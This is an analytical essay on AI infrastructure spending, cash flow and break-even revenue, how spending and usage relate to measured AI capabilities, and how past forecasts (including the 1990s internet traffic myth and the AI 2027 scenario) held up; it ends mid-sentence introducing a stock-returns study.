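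The average also hides large differences between the companies. On Epoch AI's trends, Oracle had already crossed and Amazon was about to, while Alphabet and Meta would cross in 2027 and Microsoft in 2028. The credit-rating agency S&P Global Ratings is more pessimistic. It expects negative free operating cash flow at all five companies and SpaceX in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029 (Gibson, 2026, *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*). The two forecasts disagree about Microsoft by about two years, unless they define cash flow differently.

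A company can run out of free cash while still reporting a profit, because of depreciation. When it buys $40 billion of chips and expects them to last four years, it pays the $40 billion up front but subtracts only $10 billion a year from its profit. If it assumes six years instead, the annual charge falls to $6.7 billion and profit rises, though the chips and the cash spent are the same.

### A break-even estimate

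Depreciation also allows a rough estimate of how much revenue the investment needs. Suppose $600 billion of the four largest US spenders' planned investment for 2026 is for AI.

1. Divide the money by type. At Google's proportions, 65% ($390 billion) goes to servers and networking and 35% ($210 billion) to buildings and power.
2. Spread each cost over its lifetime. With four years for servers and 20 for buildings, depreciation is $97.5 billion plus $10.5 billion, or $108 billion a year.
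3. Divide by the margin, meaning the share of revenue left after electricity, staff and all other running costs. If it is 40%, customers have to pay $270 billion a year.

| Lifetime of servers | Revenue needed at a 40% margin | At a 60% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $351bn | $234bn |
| 4 years | $270bn | $180bn |
| 6 years | $189bn | $126bn |

Goldman Sachs's figure of about $300 billion a year in AI revenue is close to the four-year estimate. At a 40% margin, that revenue would cover these costs if the servers lasted a little over three and a half years.

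Breaking even in this sense leaves nothing for investors. If they wanted a 10% annual return on the money still tied up in the equipment, the $270 billion would rise to about $365 billion. The estimate also covers only one year of investment. If the companies spent $600 billion every year, then after four years they would be paying for four sets of servers at once and would need nearly $1.1 trillion a year to break even.

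OpenAI and Anthropic earned $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion at an annual rate. That is 40% of the $270 billion, though much of the equipment bought in 2026 won't start producing revenue until 2027. Google, Microsoft and Meta also earn money from AI that they don't report separately, for example through better-targeted advertising. The labs' payments for cloud services shouldn't be added to the total, because they come out of revenue already counted.

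A chip's useful lifetime is hard to estimate because an old chip may keep working but earn less. Matsuoka estimates the cost of moving a petabyte of data from a chip's memory, a step that limits how fast a model can generate text. The cost is about 17 cents on a new GB300, including the purchase price, and about 5 cents on an H100 that is already paid off. Owners of old chips can therefore cut prices to a level at which buyers of new ones lose money. This supports assuming long lifetimes, but it also suggests that a chip will earn less in its later years, which a flat annual estimate ignores.

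Matsuoka finds that chips bought at 2026 prices would be hard to pay off even if the best models keep their high prices. About 31% of the tokens the chips produce would have to sell at the best models' prices, but he considers only 10–20% plausible. Chips bought in 2027 would need only 8–11%, because the next generation moves much more data per dollar.

### Is the spending a bubble?

The cash-flow trends could support the view that spending is outrunning demand, as could OpenAI's finances, since its revenue stalled while its commitments stood at about 15 times its run rate. S&P lists overcapacity as a risk it is monitoring. Matsuoka gives a 25% probability to a crash in which AI becomes a cheap commodity, and estimates that token demand must roughly double every year for four years to keep the planned capacity solvent. The required growth ranges from 1.6-fold to 2.4-fold a year, depending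 on how quickly models become more efficient. Google's developer traffic grew about 4.6-fold in the past year, far above that range, but one year of growth at one company is limited evidence about the next four years, and the tokens also have to sell at a profitable price.

The other side argues that capacity is sold out. Microsoft and Google say that demand exceeds what they can supply, but cloud companies have an interest in saying so. Anthropic's accounts are better evidence because they show what a buyer paid. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which it says cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year ones. Anthropic would not have paid extra if it could have bought enough capacity at the normal price. The purchase turned what would have been an operating profit into a loss, so Anthropic must have expected to lose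 customers or research time without it.

Both sides could be right, because they are talking about different years. A shortage in 2026 shows that companies ordered too few data centers earlier. The data centers they are ordering now will open in 2028 or later and will need customers who have not yet signed up or who, like OpenAI, have promised to pay more than they currently earn. OpenAI's stalled revenue does not necessarily mean that demand has weakened, since sources blamed a disappointing model and its customers may have moved to competitors that need the same chips. Total revenue across the labs is therefore a better test of demand than any one company's. Short-term computing prices may give an earlier warning of a surplus, because they would probably fall well before long-term contracts came up for renewal.

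## What usage and spending reveal about AI capabilities

Anthropic's willingness to pay extra for scarce computing capacity is evidence that customers want its models, but weaker evidence that the models are getting better. People often read spending and usage figures as evidence of improvement. They reason that developers buy computing capacity and use it to train models and run experiments, which makes the models better. Better models attract more use, and the revenue pays for more chips. If each step worked at a steady rate, people could track AI capabilities from capex and token counts without testing the models.

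There is solid evidence that more computing produces better models. According to Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a tenfold increase in computing took the company's model from matching a leading open base model (one that has been through only the first stage of training) to beating every public base model at predicting text. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and models have improved throughout that period. It is less clear whether the amount and timing of spending indicate how much models improve and when. Checking this requires a measure of capability that doesn't depend on spending or the number of users.

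### Two measures of capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. The index avoids this by estimating each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, much as an exam board does when students sit different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability:

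chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. On a question where a is 1 and b is 0, models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 would have a 50%, 73% and 88% chance of answering correctly.

Epoch AI fixes the ECI scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so percentage growth in the index is meaningless, but analysts can compare how many points it gains per year in different periods. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the non-reasoning models before them.

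METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to picture, the time horizon. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then gave the tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. If a model succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, its horizon is two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself takes, and a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can do any two-hour job.

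METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. The 27-hour figure comes from a newer and harder set of tasks, so the 4.2-month doubling time implied by those two horizons mixes results from two different tests.

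Both measures rely heavily on tasks with answers that a computer can check, which are the tasks developers have trained their models hardest on. Epoch AI found faster progress since 2024 on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth, based on a test that allows models five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up, though it has only about a year of earlier data. METR's *Notes*, a collection of short research updates, report that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models some of its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

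### Computing slowed down while capability sped up

Growth in the computing power of new AI chips slowed from roughly 6-fold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold since 2024, while the ECI's rise sped up from 6 points a year to 14. The index therefore didn't gain a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in the computing power of new chips. On a logarithmic scale, 6-fold growth is 0.78 of a tenfold increase and 2.5-fold growth is 0.40, so the index gained about 8 points per tenfold increase in the earlier period and about 35 in the later one. The periods match only roughly, since Epoch AI's slower ECI trend runs to February 2025, but an error in the dates couldn't produce a fourfold difference.

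Chips take time to matter, which offers one defense of the spending argument. Perhaps the chips that companies bought in 2023 produced the better models of late 2024. That would also explain why the best ECI score barely moved during the 2023 boom, from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus eleven months later. But the same delay implies that capability growth should have slowed in 2025 and 2026, as the slower chip sales worked their way through. It hasn't. The ECI trend line stood at 168 in mid-November 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. (Epoch AI revised the index's method that month, so the comparison is approximate.)

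Scores for individual models also cast doubt on whether scaling up training reliably makes models more capable. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest known training run, according to Epoch AI. It scored 146.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), level with OpenAI's o3, which was three months older, and barely above the 146.4 of OpenAI's o4-mini. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was larger than its predecessors but scored 137.6 in February 2025, below the 142.7 that the company's reasoning model o1 had reached two months earlier.

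Money can still matter by paying for the experiments that lead to new methods. According to media reports summarized by Epoch AI, OpenAI used most of its computing in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers. Nobody knows in advance which experiment will work, so results are likely to arrive much less evenly than spending. Reasoning models were one such result, and they explain the break in the trend better than the supply of chips does. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each capability measure and checked how well each predicted later results. On the three measures where progress sped up, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models.

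### The fall in pretraining loss

The clearest case of progress that spending data would have missed concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers track it with a figure called loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation:

1. Give the model some text it hasn't seen, and note the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next.
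2. Take the natural logarithm of each probability and drop the minus sign.
3. Average the results. A lower average means better predictions.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argues that progress in prediction is the key to understanding advances in AI (Pachocki, 2026). The post reports the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of OpenAI's own code. The main values are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). These values imply that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

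Most of that gain is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to METR's copy of the data, which covers 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the amount of computing and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

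By a rough calculation, steady growth in chips could explain little of this. The calculation assumes that each doubling of computing cuts the loss by the same amount, and that the slow decline came from computing growing 2.5-fold a year. A decline seven times as fast would then require computing to grow about 670-fold a year, far faster than anything in the chip or capex figures.

However, the flat stretch before 2026 is part of the explanation. In a comment on METR's analysis, posted in the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to make its pretraining runs larger. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming together at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ideas its researchers had already worked out, and then scaled up on chips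 it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but considers it the default explanation. It doesn't require sudden help from AI, and it implies that the steep decline could level off once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

OpenAI's measurement method may also account for part of the ratio. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the figures don't correct for a new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected switch would have hidden some of the progress before 2026 and inflated the sevenfold figure. The switch couldn't have caused the drop two years later. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve.

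### Why capex would not have shown it

Capex records when a company buys chips, but the improvement came when OpenAI learned to use them better. Capex totals are also too coarse to show a single training run. Magic estimates that training a model as good as its own with ordinary methods would cost more than $100 million. Even a $1 billion run would be less than 0.5% of the $210 billion that the four largest US spenders invested in the third quarter of 2026.

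Improving training methods and data mostly requires spending on salaries and data, neither of which counts as capex. To estimate the gains from such improvements, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took the best public training method and the best public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on different combinations and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the computing needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer methods cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, a dollar of computing was 44 times as effective in 2025 as in 2019, nearly doubling each year, before counting any improvement in chips. The experiments were tiny by commercial standards, so the gains at leading developers could be larger or smaller.

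In a more extreme case, Magic matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the computing, for roughly $500,000. Ranking developers by spending would have placed Magic far behind companies whose base models it had equaled.

Loss is also an incomplete measure, because it leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and listed drawbacks of using loss to set limits on development. One is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and its developers reward good results. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, the ECI score of OpenAI's models rose from 126 to 153.

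*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a similar example, in which GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In Epoch AI's September data, the scores are 129 and 147, so comparisons should use scores from the same version of the index.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight score did (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). So about half of the progress in these models seems to have come from outside pretraining, though the share may differ for closed models.

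Even someone who knew in advance what training loss OpenAI's models would reach could not have predicted what the models would be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Capital spending is several steps further removed from those abilities than loss is.

### AI use inside the laboratories

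AI developers' own use of AI differs from other use because it could directly raise capability. When agents help researchers build the next model, the tokens they use contribute to progress as well as indicate it.

OpenAI has published the most detail. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), it reported that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices. When given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without help, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

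Spending rose much faster than success. A chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher spending about $50 a day in April, so daily use grew almost 50-fold in six months, while the success rate doubled in seven months. Some of the extra use probably went to longer jobs that the two-to-four-hour group leaves out. The success rate also isn't based on a fixed set of tasks, because researchers choose what to give the agents. They may try harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold the rate down, or learn which tasks suit the agents, which would raise it.

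Google DeepMind's experience shows that heavy AI use does not necessarily speed up progress. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code by October, yet the laboratory's internal capability index kept rising at the same rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing and organizational investment.

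The parts of research that AI doesn't speed up can produce such a result. Suppose a project takes 100 days: 40 writing code, 40 waiting for experiments to run, and 20 deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the project still takes 65 days, so the team works only about 1.5 times as fast. Even instant coding would only cut it to 60. This is one reason to be careful with Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues in the *Notes* that the figure implies coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive, but a laboratory of such researchers would still have to wait for its chips to run experiments.

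Google's message changed within weeks. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI, and AI's help would have kept it on trend. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing gains too recent for the October index. Neither statement came with an estimate of how fast Google would have progressed without AI, which readers would need to judge between them.

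METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine that evidence, since much of it had several plausible interpretations.

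Others have explained the public part differently. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), a pseudonymous blogger looked at each company's best ECI scores separately. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's stayed the same until late 2025, then also roughly doubled. Nobody credited OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, which were not good enough at the time. Anthropic's speed-up may be the same gain from reasoning training, a year later. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another forum user redrew METR's graph with different selections of models. A one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fit the points well.

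The evidence that Anthropic sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence for why. Its spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year, which could also explain some of the gain. Future models should help distinguish the explanations. If reasoning training caused the speedup, Anthropic's progress should continue steadily at the new rate. If AI's help caused it, progress should keep accelerating as the agents improve, unless waiting for chips holds it back.

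### When capability drives use and spending

A correlation between use and capability could also arise because better models cause people to use AI more. Willison's chart suggests an example. OpenAI researchers' daily spending hovered around $150 in June and July 2026 and then climbed to roughly $600 by late August. His best guess is that staff had just received the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. The company can't have quadrupled its stock of chips in a month, so a better tool is a more likely cause than more capacity. (Token leaderboards have pushed up internal use at other companies without any change in the models.)

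The same pattern appears in mathematics, outside the laboratories. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Mathematicians had been able to afford chatbots for years, so price can't explain the increase. Some may have become more willing to admit using AI, but 6% of the August preprints credited it with a substantial research contribution, which would have been hard to get from a much weaker model.

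Capability can also drive investment. AI computing surged in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, because investors saw what the models could do and paid for chips. The best ECI score then stayed almost level for the rest of the year, so that year's spending reflected earlier rather than current progress.

Timing helps show whether better models are increasing usage or investment is improving models. A new model can change how much people use AI within days, while new investment usually takes a year or more to improve models because data centers take time to build. A single change can also raise both token use and capability. Reasoning models score higher on benchmarks partly because they generate long hidden reasoning, which also adds to token counts. Tokens and capability rose together from late 2024 partly for this reason.

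### Cheap models and the frontier

Total AI use mostly reflects whether models are good enough and affordable, and that can change even when the best models don't improve. In 2023 and early 2024, developers improved their cheaper models and gained many more customers, though no model clearly beat GPT-4. Cheap models have since trailed the best models more closely, according to Epoch AI's scores.

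| First to reach the level | ECI score | Cheaper model that later passed it | ECI score | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 126.2 | GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | 126.9 | 16 months |
| o3, April 2025 | 147.1 | Gemini 3 Flash, December 2025 | 151.7 | 8 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 153.1 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 154.4 | 6 months |

Several of these scores differ by less than their margins of error, so the delays could be off by a few months. Still, they suggest that growth in the use of cheap models reflects what the best models could do six months to a year earlier. For example, Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest Chinese open-weight models that became popular on OpenRouter, scored 151.0 in April 2026, a level that Gemini 3 Pro had passed the previous November. Its popularity was evidence about price and the spread of good models, but not about how capable the best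 ones were.

AI capabilities can also advance without affecting usage. OpenAI's loss chart includes an internal model that predicts text better than any model the company has released. No customer has used it, so it adds nothing to the revenue or token counts of OpenAI's products. The same is partly true of models with a limited release, such as Claude Mythos Preview.

### Which inferences hold

Training and experiments both need computing power, so several years of rising investment support a forecast that models will improve, but not a forecast of how much. A one-year pause in capital spending would be poor evidence that progress had stopped, because developers could keep improving their methods on the chips they had, as OpenAI may have done in 2026. A pause of several years would be more serious, since researchers would eventually run short of capacity for experiments.

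Usage figures are most informative just after a release. If customers who can easily switch start buying more of a new model, and its price hasn't dropped, the model probably does something for them that the old one didn't. A stall in use is much weaker evidence about capabilities. OpenAI's annualized revenue stalled in the autumn of 2026, but in November its GPT-6.2 Astra roughly caught up with Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of the ECI.

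Heavy use of AI inside a laboratory shows that staff find it worth using, or that their managers expect them to use it. To infer that research has sped up, an analyst needs scores on the same tests over several years and a way to subtract the effects of extra computing and new training methods. METR came closest to having this evidence for Anthropic, but most of what it saw remains confidential.

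## How well these figures have predicted what came next

A leading indicator has to change before the thing it predicts, and by a fairly stable interval. If it changes six months ahead one time and four years ahead the next, people can't use it to decide when to act. It also has to improve on forecasts made without it.

Most AI figures rise every year, so almost any of them will seem to predict the others. A forecaster can test whether a figure is useful by checking whether adding it makes forecasts more accurate. Suppose that extending last year's growth misses the next year's revenue by 20% on average. Capex is useful only if adding it to the calculation reduces that average miss, for example to 15%. The test should use only the figures available at the time, since companies and statisticians revise them later.

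There are only three or four annual observations of the AI boom, too few to establish a stable interval, but the record of the 1990s internet boom is complete.

### The internet traffic myth

In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid fiber-optic cable believing that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year. *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*, a 1998 paper by AT&T researchers Coffman and Odlyzko, estimated that traffic was only about doubling each year.

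The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days was roughly right for a short time. Monthly traffic on the main US links rose from about 16 terabytes in December 1994 to 1,500 two years later, more than ninefold a year, according to Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*. In 1997 traffic went back to doubling each year, but people kept quoting the old rate.

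The claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days gained authority as it spread. Dreazen's Wall Street Journal article, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, traces it to a 1997 paper by the software company Inktomi. That paper quoted Mike O'Dell, chief scientist of UUNet, a WorldCom subsidiary that ran one of the largest internet networks. The US Commerce Department repeated the claim in its 1998 report, *The Emerging Digital Economy* by Margherio, Henry and colleagues, which credits the estimate to UUNet on page 8 but states it as fact in the introduction. The Associated Press then reported the claim with the attribution "the government said".

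UUNet may have been describing capacity rather than traffic. People familiar with the company told Dreazen that it routinely counted fiber capacity as traffic. Odlyzko's *Re* (2010), a message to a mailing list for network engineers, says UUNet's executives mostly meant capacity, and only their own network's. Another message on the list, Coluccio's *Re* (2010), reproduces Odlyzko's notes on an email O'Dell wrote at the end of 2000. By then O'Dell was describing traffic as doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold.

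Odlyzko's *Internet growth* showed that simple arithmetic would have exposed the error in claims that traffic was doubling every three months. Doubling at that rate from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000 would have multiplied traffic almost 17 million times. Even with a generous count of 500 million users, traffic would have averaged 1.5 million bits a second per user. Most users had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits a second.

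Engineers at the large networks knew by the late 1990s that the claim was false, but didn't say so in public. Andrew Odlyzko's *off-topic* summarizes the reasons they gave years later. Some didn't want to criticize a colleague in front of outsiders. Others found the myth useful for getting money out of their employers. One company feared that admitting to slower growth would make people think it was losing market share. When Odlyzko told managers at AT&T's internet service that traffic was only doubling each year, many seemed disappointed, even though their own traffic was quadrupling, which meant their market share was doubling.

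Investors also applied the internet's supposed growth rate to the whole long-distance network. At the end of 1997, the internet used only 10% of long-distance bandwidth. Voice calls used 45% and grew 10% a year, and companies' private data lines used 45% and grew 40% a year. At those rates, total demand over four years should have grown by a factor of

0.45 × 1.1⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.10 × 2⁴ ≈ 4

Odlyzko's estimate of the actual growth in total demand is also about fourfold. Over the same four years, US fiber capacity grew about 500-fold, because the country had five times as many miles of fiber and better optics let each fiber carry 100 times as much data. If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, total demand would have grown about 2,500-fold, and even that capacity would have been too small.

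By 2002, companies were using only 2.7% of the installed fiber in the United States. Bandwidth prices had fallen by an average of 65% in each of the previous two years, and most of the long-haul data carriers had filed for bankruptcy. Yet internet traffic grew more than 30-fold between December 1997 and December 2002, and it kept growing during the crash. Odlyzko adds that telecom companies' total revenue from services also kept rising, while equipment suppliers collapsed. Investors correctly predicted that the internet would become enormous, but they lost money because they misjudged how fast it would grow.

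In *The Growth Rate and the Nature of Internet Traffic*, Odlyzko (2017) argues that the 1997 slowdown in traffic growth gave early warning that the bubble would burst, which would be a lead of about three years. But engineers told Odlyzko that an equipment shortage had caused much of the slowdown, so it was unclear at the time how much demand had weakened. It is similarly unclear how well a company's token count reflects demand when the company is short of chips.

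Coffman and Odlyzko measured internet traffic correctly but overestimated its future growth. They expected traffic to keep doubling every year for a decade or more. Growth slowed substantially in the 2000s, and by 2015 it was 20–30% a year in industrialized countries.

The AI boom resembles the dot-com boom in scale more than in financing. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that capex relative to depreciation has passed its dot-com peak, but that the AI build-out does not yet have the kind of financing that made the dot-com boom fragile.

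### Forecasts of capital spending

Forecasts of AI spending have so far been too low. Goldman Sachs notes that at the start of both 2024 and 2025, the analyst consensus implied that hyperscalers' capex would grow about 20% that year. It grew more than 50% both times. For 2026, Finviz's *AI Overdrive* reports that the consensus rose by $127 billion during a single earnings season, from $540 billion to $667 billion.

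The table compares these forecasts with the yearly totals in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The last column shows what the forecast would have been if it had assumed the same percentage growth as the year before.

| Year | Capex | Consensus at the start of the year | Previous year's growth repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $241bn | $185bn (23% too low) | $149bn (38% too low) |
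| 2025 | $416bn | $289bn (30% too low) | $377bn (9% too low) |
| 2026 | $777bn (not yet final) | $540bn (about 30% too low) | $718bn (8% too low) |

Assuming that capex would grow at the previous year's rate was more accurate than professional forecasts in two years out of three, but this rule fails when the trend changes. Capex grew 21% in 2022, so the rule would have predicted $193 billion for 2023, but companies spent $154 billion. Consensus forecasts err because they are still based on the assumption that growth will soon return to normal. Vanguard's chart shows about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then almost no growth through 2030. Goldman Sachs considers the 2027 projections too conservative, but a forecaster who always adds 30% to the consensus will make the largest error in the year when spending stops growing.

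Goldman's forecast for 2026 was half right. In January, its analysts expected AI spending to exceed the consensus but grow more slowly than in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Spending did exceed the consensus, but its growth rate rose from 73% to 87%, according to Vanguard's figures.

Companies' own guidance has been more accurate than analysts' forecasts, since companies know what they have ordered and analysts have to guess. Fitzgerald puts the combined guidance from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at about $640 billion in January 2026 and $720 billion to $740 billion in October, an increase of 13–16%. Amazon's guidance rose 10%, the midpoints of Google's and Meta's rose 11% and 12%, and Microsoft's rose 21%. Microsoft's January figure was Fitzgerald's estimate, so some of that error was Fitzgerald's.

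Forecasts have also changed quickly late in the year. In August, TrendForce forecast that capex at nine companies would total $886.7 billion in 2026, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). By October, it had raised that forecast by 8% to $957 billion, Telecompaper reported. Some of the increase may reflect higher prices rather than more chips.

Epoch AI's projection that capex at five large companies would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026 has held up well. Fitzgerald's figures cover all of them except Oracle. The four companies' combined free cash flow over the previous twelve months fell from $150.6 billion to $62.4 billion in the third quarter, so that quarter's free cash flow was $88 billion lower than a year earlier. They had averaged $52 billion a quarter in the year to September 2025, so they probably ran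 a combined deficit of about $36 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The projection's timing was partly lucky, because Google's result also included a European fine and a bill for inventory to support its chip sales.

None of this shows that the spending was wise. Fiber capacity also grew rapidly until 2001, and someone who had correctly predicted that growth would still not have known whether customers would use it.

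### Forecasts of token volume

Kindig (2026), in *AI Token Demand is Shattering Forecasts*, an investment newsletter, collects several token forecasts that turned out too low:

- **Dell.** Jeffery Clarke, the computer maker's chief operating officer, said in October 2025 that the company had once expected 1 quadrillion tokens by 2028. "Now it's 57 quadrillion, and I'm sure we're wrong."
- **Tirias Research.** In 2023 this consulting firm expected annual token output to reach 20 trillion by the end of 2024. It later estimated the actual figure at 667 trillion, 33 times as much. In mid-2025 it forecast 76.9 quadrillion a year by 2030.
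- **Goldman Sachs.** In May 2026 the bank estimated current use at 5.6 quadrillion tokens a month and forecast 47 quadrillion a month in 2028 and almost 120 quadrillion by mid-2030.

Kindig estimates that the world consumed about 370 trillion tokens a day in July 2026, or 135 quadrillion a year, and concludes that consumption had already reached 2.4 times Dell's forecast for 2028. Kindig takes Clarke's figure of 57 quadrillion tokens to be for a year, but Clarke's remark doesn't give a period. If he meant 57 quadrillion a month, Dell's forecast was close to Goldman's for the same year, and it is far too early to judge its accuracy.

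Actual token use is as uncertain as the forecasts. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) puts global use at 5 to 7 quadrillion tokens a month, about half of Kindig's estimate of 11 quadrillion. The lower estimate comes to 60 to 84 quadrillion a year, which is only slightly above Dell's figure, even if that figure is annual, and about level with what Tirias expected for 2030. Google and China alone accounted for more than 7 quadrillion a month in the spring of 2026, so the lower estimate probably leaves out much of China's use. If Tirias counts only the tokens that models write, as the word "output" suggests, neither estimate is directly comparable with its forecast.

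The early forecasts were too low. Goldman says this is because nobody was talking about agents a year earlier. Because agents reread so much, the forecasters may have been much less wrong about useful work than about tokens. Kindig also sells stock research to people who want to profit from AI, and had no reason to mention accurate forecasts in an article about the ones AI has exceeded.

One example in the newsletter shows the danger of overcorrecting a forecast. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in 2026. In the first quarter, its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold, which would have made the plan look far too low. But growth slowed over the next two quarters, and third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year before, close to the plan. As a forecast, the annualized first-quarter rate was nearly seven times too high.

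### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, tells a detailed story in which AI automates its own research and soon surpasses people. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands for whichever developer is in the lead. It includes numbers that readers can check.

AI 2027 forecast that its fictional AI company, OpenBrain, would take in about $45 billion of revenue in 2026, up from $4 billion in 2024. At their latest pace, Anthropic will finish the year with about $53 billion and OpenAI with about $35 billion. The forecast falls between the two, which is a very good result for one made 20 months earlier.

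AI 2027 seems to have predicted large investments too early. In the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain has spent $100 billion by late 2025 on data centers with computing power equal to 2.5 million H100s. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million at that time, so one company would have needed more than 60% of the total to match OpenBrain. The scenario's cost per H100-equivalent was about right, at $40,000 compared with about $50,000 at Amazon's New Carlisle site.

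The scenario's accurate revenue figures only weakly support its other claims. Growth from $4 billion to $45 billion is 3.4-fold a year, and someone who expected no automation of research could have made the same forecast by assuming that the leading company's sales would keep more than tripling each year. The scenario's most important claims concern how much AI speeds up AI research, and testing them requires the kind of evidence METR collected at Anthropic.

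### What stock prices reveal

Borri and colleagues tested whether token data can predict something investors care about. They licensed records of 380 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter between January 2024 and April 2026, covering more than 400 models. Their method has four steps:

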